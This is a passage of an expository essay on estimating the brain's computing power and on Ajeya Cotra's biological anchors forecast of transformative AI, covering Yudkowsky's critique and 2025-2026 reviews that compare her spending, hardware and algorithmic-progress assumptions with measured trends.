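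He scaled the retina estimates up to the whole brain by multiplying them by 1,000 to 1 million, depending on whether he compared the two by neurons, synapses, volume, weight or energy use. This gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain using Moravec's retina figure, and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s using the neural networks. The choice of program changes the answer even more than the multiplier, which Moravec and Sandberg had argued over.

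Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he started from EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It needs 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s for ten images a second, which is about as fast as people can recognise them. People can name many more kinds of object and are harder to fool with altered pictures, so in his middle case he multiplied by 100. He then guessed that this work occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, which contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons:

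(10^10 × 100) / (1% × 1% to 10%) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

With other guesses he got results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He called the multiplier and the share of the cortex "very made-up", so the match with his mechanistic range is only weak support.

The brain's energy supply offers a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information releases at least 0.69 × k × T of heat, where T is the temperature and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

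20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

The limit is about 10^21 operations per second if each operation erases 8 bits, and about 10^19 if each erases about 500 bits, as in today's multiplier circuits. This isn't a strict limit on the brain, because a machine can in principle compute while erasing almost nothing. But several experts were confident that the brain operates far below the physical limit. A single spike in the cortex releases at least 10 billion times kT of energy.

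Merkle's 1989 calculation also used the brain's energy, but he needed to know how far apart synapses are along a signal's path. Landauer's principle gives an upper limit without that anatomical detail, but the limit is far higher than his estimate.

Carlsmith only sketched the communication method, which assumes that brains and computers strike a similar balance between calculating and moving data. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with Nvidia's V100, a chip that performs 10^14 FLOP/s. He estimated that the chip moves data ten times as fast as the brain over short distances and 300 times as fast over long ones, which suggests the brain does no more computing than the chip.

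Comparing memory suggests the opposite. Storing one byte for each synapse would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Assuming a similar balance can therefore give very different answers, depending on which resource the comparison starts from.

| Method | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|
| Modelling cells and synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, with Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
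| Retina, with neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | At most 10^14 |
| Communication, using AI Impacts' count of traversed edges | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He saw a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed.

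### The older estimates on the same scale

Carlsmith gave more detailed probabilities for one kind of program, a model with a separate unit for every neuron and synapse. He gave a 15 percent chance that such a model would need less than 10^13 FLOP/s, 30 percent that it would need 10^13 to 10^15, 30 percent for 10^15 to 10^17, 20 percent for 10^17 to 10^21, and 5 percent for anything higher.

Adding up these probabilities gives the chance that a given earlier estimate of the brain's speed would be enough for a model of this kind. The table treats one operation as one FLOP. It includes Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for simulating a human personality, in which he allowed 1,000 calculations for each spike at a synapse.

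| Estimate | Operations per second | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^12 | Under 15% |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 15% |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 15% to 45% |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 45% to 75% |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper limit | 10^17 | 75% |
| Emulation, spiking network | 10^18 | 75% to 95% |
| Kurzweil, 2005, personality | 10^19 | 75% to 95% |
| Emulation, electrophysiology | 10^22 | Over 95% |
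| Emulation, metabolism | 10^25 | Over 95% |

Moravec's figures look low here partly because he didn't intend to model every neuron, and Carlsmith thought programs might well work without doing so. Kurzweil's 1999 figure is better than the reasoning behind it. He assumed a firing rate that was far too high but only one calculation per signal, which may be too few, so the two errors partly cancel.

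The emulation figures are higher because a copy of a particular brain may need detail that doesn't affect how well it performs a task. Markram estimated that simulating every molecule in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, which is 4 × 10^14 times as much as Carlsmith thought would probably be enough for human performance.

A V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020, so ten of them supplied 10^15 FLOP/s for about $100,000. If speed had been all that AI lacked, many universities could have owned a machine with human abilities. Ten V100s had far too little memory to store a value for every synapse. The world's supercomputers had much more, but nobody had a program that would give them human abilities.

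### Why Cotra counted training

Programmers don't know how to write the software for most human abilities by hand, but training can turn computing and data into programs they couldn't write. An estimate of the computing needed for training therefore accounts for part of the difficulty of creating the software, which Moravec and Kurzweil had to argue about separately.

Cotra presented her estimate in a long draft, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). The interviewer in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) described it as an attempt to build a probabilistic model of when powerful AI might appear. She used quantities from biology, which she called anchors, to guess how many FLOP training such an AI would take, and then estimated when a developer could pay for them.

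She defined transformative AI as software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used a similar definition in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, published on his blog, Cold Takes. He focused on systems that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

Cotra's dates are not directly comparable with Kurzweil's 2029, because hers are for transformative AI and his is for human-level AI. A system that could do scientific research but couldn't tell a good joke or comfort a child might transform the world without matching people at everything. A system that could do everything a person can would be human-level AI, but it might change very little if it cost $1 million an hour to run.

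### A childhood as a training run

Cotra's simplest anchor assumes that training an AI takes as much computing as a human brain does while its owner grows up. With 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and a billion seconds, or about 32 years, of experience, the total is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Training runs were already close to this target. Cotra noted that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had taken about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and cost roughly $1 million. At that price, 10^24 FLOP would have cost less than $8 million in 2020. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost about $770 million.

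Training would probably take more computing than the lifetime anchor implies. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a neural network usually starts with random numbers. Networks also tend to need far more practice than people. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained by playing almost 5 million games of Go against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

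### Evolution, the genome and neural networks

At the other extreme, Cotra supposed that training would take as much computation as evolution did. She estimated the computation performed in all animal brains, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans, at about 10^41 FLOP. That is 10^17 times as much as one human lifetime, or 56 doublings. Developers might need much less, because evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, and most of those brains belonged to animals that contributed nothing to the evolution of human brains. She gave this anchor a weight of 10 percent.

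The genome anchor is an intermediate case. It assumes a program that runs at about the speed of a brain but has only as many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as the human genome has bytes. The genome holds less than a billion bytes, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, this anchor assumes that training resembles evolution. Training would search for a compact set of instructions for building a mind, much as evolution found the genome.

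Cotra put most weight on three neural network anchors. They assume a network that needs about as much computing to run as a brain, and that learns in much the same way as existing networks. She used theory and experiments on current networks to estimate how many examples such a network would need. The total also depends on how long it takes to tell whether the network has done well, which she called the horizon length:

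training FLOP = FLOP/s to run the network × seconds per example × number of examples

A network that predicts the next word in a sentence can get feedback immediately, while one that runs a business may have to wait months for it. Suppose a network runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^14 examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^29 FLOP. If each lasts a day, it takes about 10^34, and if each lasts a year, about 3 × 10^36. Training the same network can therefore take 30 million times as much computing, depending on the task.

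Cotra didn't know which horizon transformative AI would require, so she divided 65 percent of the weight between short, medium and long ones.

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing while a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, slower feedback | 30% |
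| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, very slow feedback | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed program with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More computing than any anchor suggests | 10% |

The weights for the three neural network anchors come from CeSIA. Some other summaries give 20 percent to the short horizon and 15 percent to the long one, which would make the forecast slightly earlier. According to Epoch AI, the remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

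Each anchor is a range of values, because none of the quantities behind it is known exactly. Cotra used the anchors' weights to combine these ranges into a single distribution, which gives the probability that a given amount of computing would have been enough to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020.

### From an amount of computing to a year

To turn this distribution into dates, Cotra forecast how much a developer would spend on one training run, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how far better methods would reduce the amount required. Multiplying the three gives the effective compute available in a given year:

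effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from algorithmic progress

She guessed that the most expensive training run would cost about $20 million at the end of 2020, $80 million a year later and $1 billion in 2025. She expected spending to double about every two years from then until 2040, as companies realised how valuable transformative AI would be. Growth would then slow, and spending would level off at 1 percent of the output of the largest national economy. She took the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as guides to how much a country might devote to a single project.

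Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress partly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that recognise images. The computing needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy had halved every 13 to 16 months. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can improve a program faster when they can measure its success on a narrow task. She used halving times of roughly two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

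Her hardware forecast depended partly on new technologies, such as computers that calculate with light. She considered it reasonably solid until about 2040 and much less reliable after that. Of all her estimates, she thought the hardware prices were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" because she had not read the chip industry's own forecasts or interviewed hardware experts.

A rough calculation for 2040 shows how the pieces fit together. If spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, it reaches about $180 billion. AlphaStar's cost implies a price of about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. If that doubles every two and a half years, roughly the rate for graphics processors between 2006 and 2021, a dollar buys 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP in 2040. If the computing required halves every three years, the gain over twenty years is a factor of about 100. The effective compute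 is then

1.8 × 10^11 dollars × 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar × 100 ≈ 6 × 10^32 FLOP

The probability for 2040 is the share of Cotra's distribution that lies below this number. This number is 600 million times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime, but about 170 million times too small to match the computation of evolution. Repeating the calculation for each year gives a curve that rises as more of the distribution becomes affordable.

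Cheaper hardware accounts for only about a third of the yearly growth in this example. Moravec and Kurzweil could have made the same hardware forecast and still expected much less computing to be available for AI, because their formula left out rising budgets and better training methods.

With growth on all three fronts, effective compute doubles about 1.2 times a year until 2040, so a tenfold error in the amount of training needed moves the date by less than three years. But the gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors would still take 46 years to cross at that pace, and longer once spending slows. The choice of anchor therefore affects the forecast far more than a modest error in any of the trends.

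### Ten percent by 2031

Cotra's central forecast gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and a nearly 80 percent chance by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The probability could hardly go above 90 percent, because she had given a tenth of the weight to the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Only a few years later, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* said the 2052 date "no longer seems plausible".

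These figures are the chances that somebody will be able to afford the training. Treating them as the chances that transformative AI will exist assumes that a developer will attempt the training soon after it becomes affordable and that nothing else will stand in the way. A shortage of suitable data, for example, could delay transformative AI, while an entirely new method could bring it sooner.

Cotra avoided several faults of the forecasts made from 1988 to 1999. Kurzweil had used a single figure for the brain's computing power and arrived at a single year, but Cotra let the required computing vary over many orders of magnitude, so her dates reflect how little anyone knew about it. She included the computing needed for training, which the older calculations left out, and stated who would have to pay for it and how much. She also gave probabilities, which Muehlhauser had found missing from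 most old forecasts.

But her forecast still relied mainly on an estimate of how fast the brain computes. The lifetime, neural network and genome anchors all depend on that estimate, and together they carry 80 percent of the weight. If the estimate is wrong, all three are wrong in the same direction, so using several anchors protects against error less than it seems to.

She also had to extend hardware trends for decades. She put half of her probability after 2052, more than ten years beyond the point where she trusted her price forecast. The later dates in Bostrom's 1998 forecast had the same weakness.

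Cotra still needed a premise to connect computing with ability. Moravec had assumed that programmers would find the right software once their computers were fast enough, whereas Cotra assumed that training would produce it once developers could afford enough FLOP. Her premise was better supported, since by 2020 training had already produced programs that nobody could have written by hand. But Carlsmith described which abilities a given kind of training would produce as a "knotty question", and it can't be settled with quantities from biology. Cotra used her own judgement about that question to weight the anchors, and another researcher could look at the same evidence and choose very different weights.

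Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. As the title of *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* suggests, he valued it for the limits it placed on the date. For instance, if an amount of computing comparable to the whole of evolution would be enough to train the AI, the year when that becomes affordable is a rough latest date. The reliability of that limit depends on the price and spending forecasts used to calculate it.

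People could check those forecasts without waiting for transformative AI, unlike Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 and Moravec's of fifty years. Cotra had forecast the cost of the largest training run of 2025, so within five years anyone who could find out what AI companies were spending could compare her figure with the actual cost.

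## 2021 to 2026: the dispute over brain-based forecasts and how the 2020 one fared

Cotra forecast how fast spending would grow and how fast hardware and training methods would improve, and by 2025 researchers could compare those forecasts with what had happened. Her estimate of how much computation transformative AI would need was harder to check, and critics attacked it first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, read *Mind Children* at twelve. In 1999, still a teenager, he named 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself beyond human intelligence. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) dismissed all forecasts of this type, including his own, and argued that Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake.

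### The argument from twenty watts

The essay is an imaginary conversation in which Yudkowsky debates Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He begins by arguing that a forecaster would need to track both computing power and knowledge about how to build a mind. Both grow over time, but people only know how to plot computing power. The more researchers know, the less computing power they need, so the amount required falls while the amount available rises. The two lines will eventually cross, but forecasters can't say when because they can't plot the amount required.

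In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computing used by the brain, which evolved, is weak evidence of how much a program designed by people would need. He drew an analogy to energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy too differently. He thought they used computing just as differently, and that comparing operations per second sounds more sensible only because people know less about how brains compute.

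He thought that counting the computation needed for training did not fix the error. He recalled that in about 2006 someone on the internet had replaced Moravec's figure with the computation of all the brains in evolutionary history, about 10^43 operations. Cotra instead used the computation needed to train a brain-sized network. Each forecaster corrected the previous one's choice of biological quantity but kept the assumption that a known amount of computing would produce a known amount of intelligence.

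The energy comparison is a good reason not to treat the brain's figure as the most likely requirement, but it is a less convincing argument against measuring the requirement in FLOP at all. Developers had repeatedly seen neural networks improve as training compute increased, whereas giving a computer more watts doesn't by itself make its programs more capable.

### Which way the error should run

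Yudkowsky also thought that a mind could run on less computing than a brain uses. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A chip can carry out billions of steps a second, one after another, and can imitate a thousand parallel steps by doing them in turn. A slow parallel machine can't always imitate a fast serial one, because some steps depend on the result of the step before.

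Yudkowsky expected researchers to keep finding methods that needed less computing, as they had every reason to look for them. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that the computing needed would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied that rate to the past, which implied that methods had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times as much computing should then have been able to match any AI result of 2021. Playing Go at a professional level with 2006 methods should have taken only 8 to 16 times as much computing as DeepMind's AlphaGo used.

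He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with more than a few layers. In 2007 the winning entry in a contest to predict how Netflix customers would rate films averaged the results of 107 models. Nobody then had a standard way to get much better predictions by putting the same computing into one large model. New methods sometimes make possible what no affordable amount of computing could have achieved before, and a steady halving time can't describe that kind of progress.

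The imaginary Open Philanthropy then asks how Yudkowsky can know that Cotra's date is too late if the date can't be inferred from the brain's figure. He admitted that there was "some justice" in this and distinguished two claims, that people could learn very little from the biological estimate and that he had other reasons to expect AI sooner. He gave few dates of his own, though Astral Codex Ten mentions a half-serious bet in which he gave even odds on 2030.

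### Moravec's date and Karnofsky's limits

Yudkowsky's main example of failure was Moravec's supposed forecast that strong AI would arrive in 2010. In the comments on his essay, Paul Christiano replied that the forecast was about hardware, and Daniel Kokotajlo quoted a line from *Mind Children* in which Moravec put human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. The essayist Gwern added that Moravec treated cheap computing as a condition for serious research, which would then need time to produce results.

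They were right about *Mind Children*. The date of its main forecast has yet to pass, which weakens the claim that the trick "never works". Moravec's ten-year forecast from 1978 did fail and would have been a better example. The objection that brains and programs use computing differently doesn't depend on either example.

Karnofsky answered for Open Philanthropy later in December 2021, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that most of the criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had not made about how developers would build transformative AI, and that her compute estimates were not meant to settle the date by themselves. He used the method to set rough limits on the date, and thought most of the criticism did not apply to that use.

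This is a fair defence of how Karnofsky used the forecast, but Cotra had also published a median. Jacob Cannell, who defended Moravec in the discussion, agreed with Yudkowsky that several of her anchors had little basis in engineering. He expected most readers to look only at the median, even though her spreadsheet let them enter their own assumptions.

### Could a brain set an upper limit?

The researcher Carl Shulman defended the attention to hardware. The number of people working on AI had grown by only a few orders of magnitude, while computing power had grown by many more. He therefore thought hardware explained more of the progress, especially because researchers had often found new methods by experimenting on faster machines.

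People can test this with chess by running old programs on new computers. Christiano described a comparison between Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, and a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than a thousand. But software matters much more for matching the programs of 2015, because the old programs cannot make good use of very large amounts of computing.

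Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that hardware could explain progress in general. She asked whether anyone could match GPT-3 by running Eliza, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, on a larger computer. Mark Xu, another researcher, suggested that each method improves with more computing only up to a limit, and that new methods mainly raise that limit.

Kosoy saw how this could turn a biological anchor into an upper limit. If researchers always find the best method for the computing they have soon after they get it, they will match the brain when they have as much computing as it uses, or earlier if evolution did not find the best method. The argument also assumes that human researchers can find any method that evolution could.

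She pointed out that it was unclear which amount of computing to use. The date implied by Moravec's figure had already passed without human-level AI, while the computing done in a human lifetime implied a date very soon and the computing done by evolution implied one much later. She also pointed out that the argument doesn't support the neural network anchors, to which Cotra gave most of the weight, because current methods might stop improving before a brain-sized network performed like a brain.

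The amount of computing done by evolution is the safest upper limit, because evolution did produce human intelligence. On Cotra's assumptions, however, that much computing would stay out of reach for decades after her median date. A limit that late is an argument against expecting AI to take several centuries, but it doesn't help in choosing between 2030 and 2060.

### Growth of 3.6 and 10.7 times a year

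In February 2026 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed how Cotra's forecast had fared on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared the assumptions of Cotra and her colleague Tom Davidson with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it was growing by a factor of 10.7 according to Epoch AI's figures.

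Cotra forecast spending well. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February, cost $400 million to train. That is 40% of her forecast, but 20 times her starting figure for 2020. Her forecast for the price of computing was also close. She did not allow for developers running their chips for longer on each model, which made the largest runs grow faster.

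Her main error was in algorithmic progress. She expected it to add about 30 percent a year, whereas Epoch AI's estimate was 200 percent, or a factor of three. That accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, if one compares the factors on a logarithmic scale. Physical compute accounts for the rest, having grown about 3.6 times a year instead of 2.8. (The two figures of 3.6 are a coincidence.)

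Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP, and Cotra thought about 10^35 had an even chance of being enough for transformative AI. The gap is twelve orders of magnitude. The time needed to cross it at a steady rate is

years = 12 / log10(yearly growth factor)

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth as Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
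| The same, with algorithmic progress of 3 times a year | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Growth as measured | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |
| Physical compute as measured, algorithmic progress of 1.5 times a year | 5.4 | 16 | 2036 |

Cotra's own median was 2052, ten years later than the date in the first row, because she expected growth to slow. She forecast that spending would rise 50-fold between 2020 and 2025, then double only every two years. With chip prices and methods improving as before, effective compute would grow about 2.4 times a year after 2025. Growth of 3.6 times a year for five years, then 2.4 times a year, gives a date of about 2049, close to her median. The figure of 3.6 therefore overstates the long-run growth she forecast.

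The measured rate could not last forever either. Reaching 10^35 effective FLOP in 2032 would take a training run of about 3 × 10^29 physical FLOP, with better methods supplying the rest. Crox thought energy supply might hinder runs of about 10^29 FLOP, and a shortage of training data might hinder runs of about 10^30. He expected companies to need hundreds of billions of dollars each for their data centres if spending kept its pace beyond 2030. A slowdown before then would push back the date in the third row.

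### How fast do training methods improve?

Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on anything else in the model. She assumed a slower rate of progress than Hernandez and Brown's image study, which implied that algorithms improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year, measured against AlexNet, the leading program of 2012.

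According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured speed of improvement varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. By 2012 researchers had already made the easy improvements to programs that performed like AlexNet, but many remained for the most advanced systems. The review concludes that even a generous reading of the image study would have given too late a date. But using the study's rate without slowing it would have removed some of the error. If physical compute grew as Cotra expected, twelve orders of magnitude would then take about 18 years instead of 22.

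Epoch AI's factor of three is uncertain. Researchers can measure physical compute by counting chips and hours, but to measure algorithmic progress they have to guess how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one. Critics cited by Crox argue that Epoch AI mistook improvements in how efficiently existing models run for gains that would carry over to larger models. Some gains also come from settings that suit only one family of models and have to be found again for the next.

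Other evidence suggests that three is too low. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, has a larger advantage over older designs in big models than in small ones, so an experiment with small models would underestimate how much it helped. Crox used 1.5 times a year in his most cautious scenario. As the last row of the table shows, that rate moves the date from 2032 to 2036, still sixteen years before Cotra's median.

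Some people had noticed the weakness early. Nostalgebraist, a blogger who thought Cotra's forecast depended too heavily on Moore's law, mentioned almost in passing that she had based her algorithmic forecast on one paper about image programs. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted that methods would improve faster than she assumed. He also objected that she had used single values for the time better methods would take to halve the computing required. Cotra had treated the amount of computing required as highly uncertain, but not the speed at which methods would improve. As a result, her forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance to the dates that many forecasters later considered most likely.

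### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Davidson's 2023 model extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. In the model, AI systems take over a growing share of tasks, including research on chips and training methods, so the next systems arrive sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With its standard settings, the model gave a date of about 2040 for AI that could do all the work in the economy.

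According to the review, Davidson's model gives 2030 when Epoch AI's figures replace the old ones. Crox's calculation shows that faster growth only partly explains this result. He also made the target much easier to reach, and reported the effect of each change separately.

| Change to Davidson's model | AI can do all economic tasks |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
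| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox based the lower requirement on the AI systems of 2024. He guessed that the best of them, such as OpenAI's o1, could do about 2.5 percent of the work in AI research, and that they had taken about 10^27 effective FLOP to train. Davidson had assumed that going from 1 percent of tasks to all of them would take a millionfold increase in effective compute. Combining these numbers, Crox reduced the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32.

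He admitted that the 2.5 percent was hard to support with data. He thought anything from 1 to 10 percent was possible, and he built faster and slower scenarios that varied both this percentage and the assumed growth. In the fastest, AI systems could do every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened. In the slowest, they could do so only around 2035. The 2030 date is the average of his three scenarios.

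The recalculation supports the claim that Cotra's growth rates were too low. It is much weaker evidence that her method would have worked with better data, because Crox replaced her brain-based requirement with a judgement about how useful existing AI systems were. This judgement moved the date more than the new growth rates did.

A recalculated date is also only another forecast. When the review calls 2052 implausible, it compares Cotra's date with what other forecasters now expect, since nobody has yet observed the arrival of transformative AI. If it arrives in 2030, that would count against her forecast without proving it wrong, because she gave roughly a 10 percent chance to a date that early.

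### Past the computing of a lifetime

The lifetime anchor is the first of Cotra's requirements that training runs could test. GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about thirty times the 10^24 FLOP that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in a human lifetime. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to take more than 10^26 FLOP. That is a hundred lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s, or one lifetime at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

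These models also provide an independent check on how fast physical compute grew. From GPT-3 to Grok-3, the largest training runs grew about a thousandfold in less than five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

GPT-4 and Grok-3 did not change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but Cotra had not expected 10^24 FLOP, the computing of a human lifetime, to be enough for that. For each anchor, she estimated how much training compute 2020 methods would need, how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, and how far they could ever reduce it. Her median for the lifetime anchor was 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as a lifetime's computing.

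| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Halving time | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
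| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Whether anyone has reached the median of 10^28 FLOP depends on how fast algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, a 243-fold gain, Grok-3's 10^26 FLOP were equivalent to about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is above the median. At the slower pace Cotra assumed for this anchor, they were equivalent to only 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about one-fortieth of the median.

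If the faster estimate is right, developers have passed Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI. This counts against the anchor but changes her forecast little, because she gave the anchor only 5 percent of the weight, and half of that lay above the median. It is a bigger problem for anyone who took a human childhood as the most natural guide to how much training an AI needs.

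As the table shows, Cotra also capped the total improvement in methods, at 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Methods that improved threefold a year would reach that cap in just over four years, and 1,000-fold in a little over six. If Epoch AI's estimate applies to transformative AI, she underestimated how much methods could improve as well as how fast.

Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The medians for the lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 23 years to cross with growth of 3.6 times a year but less than 13 with growth of 10.7 times. If the measured growth continued, a forecaster could be wrong about the requirement by a factor of a thousand and miss the date by only three years. But limits on energy and money would probably slow growth long before it reached the higher anchors, and a large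 error in the requirement would then again put the date off by decades.

### Kidneys, leaves and worms

Crox lowered the requirement without explaining why Cotra's was so high. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the February review, found a possible flaw in how she had set it, and *Open Thread 422*, also on Astral Codex Ten, reported his objection. Cotra had estimated that 2020's AI methods were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on how human inventions compare with their natural counterparts. Her examples included dialysis machines and kidneys, solar panels and leaves, and the energy efficiency of Nvidia's V100 chip.

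Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the training methods of 2020, so someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would have reached almost the same figure. Cotra, however, reduced the requirement for every year of progress after 2020. If she had applied the same figure to the methods of 2010, ten years of threefold annual improvement would have made the requirement for 2020 about 59,000 times lower, or about 14 times lower at her rate of 30 percent a year. Alexander asked whether everyone who had studied the forecast had missed this.

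Critics made a similar complaint about the evolution anchor. Nematodes, tiny worms, are so numerous that they account for nearly all the computation in Cotra's total for animal brains. Critics thought it obvious that the thinking of individual worms had little to do with how humans evolved. Astral Codex Ten answers that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days would hardly change the median.

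That defends the number but not the method. Averaging several estimates reduces error when each is a reasonable attempt to measure the same thing. If two extreme estimates are meaningless, we have no reason to trust the one in the middle just because they cancel out. Yudkowsky had made this point in 2021, when he wrote that doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several ways would not save the result.

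### How Yudkowsky's own guesses fared

Yudkowsky suspected that a network built like GPT-3 would never get much better than he expected GPT-4 to be, however large developers made it. He thought that if AI arrived in 2040, it would come from a method Open Philanthropy didn't know about. He added that if it arrived in 2025, researchers might already know the method, but Cotra's forecast would have failed in some other way.

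One example he gave was the mixture of experts, a technique he doubted would lead anywhere. It divides a network into many smaller parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, which saves computing. Developers have since used it in many of their largest models. He was wrong about the technique, but its success fits his expectation that researchers would find methods that need less computing.

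Astral Codex Ten found no change since 2020 large enough to count as the new approach Yudkowsky had in mind. The closest came in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which uses much more computing per question. The review treats this as a change within the existing approach, too small to explain why Cotra's date was late.

Some critics disagreed because they thought training GPT-5 had probably taken less than ten times as much computing as training GPT-4, whereas each earlier model in the series had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, much of the recent improvement came from using computing in a new way, as Yudkowsky had predicted. Others replied that having a model reason at length soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

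The disagreement is partly about what counts as algorithmic progress. If every new technique counts, one can fit almost any discovery into Cotra's framework by raising one number, so it is hard to say what would refute it. If techniques like long reasoning don't count, she left out a source of progress that turned out to matter. In either case, the faster progress since 2020 came from neural networks, the approach she had given most of the weight in her forecast.

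### Cotra moves her date

Cotra had already shortened her forecast in 2022, before anyone published these comparisons, moving her median from about 2050 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2026 that her current date was probably earlier still. She attributed the 2022 change mainly to further thought and conversations with other people, rather than to events. She listed several reasons for it, but a straightforward increase in the rate of algorithmic progress was not among them.

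One reader of the review saw this as a sign that social pressure had shaped the forecast. A date in the 2050s sounded respectable in 2020, and Cotra moved hers in the same direction as the opinions around her. The reader suspected that if she had started with a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the result reasonable. Platt's law, that forecasters always put AI about thirty years away, describes the same temptation, and Cotra's first median was 32 years away.

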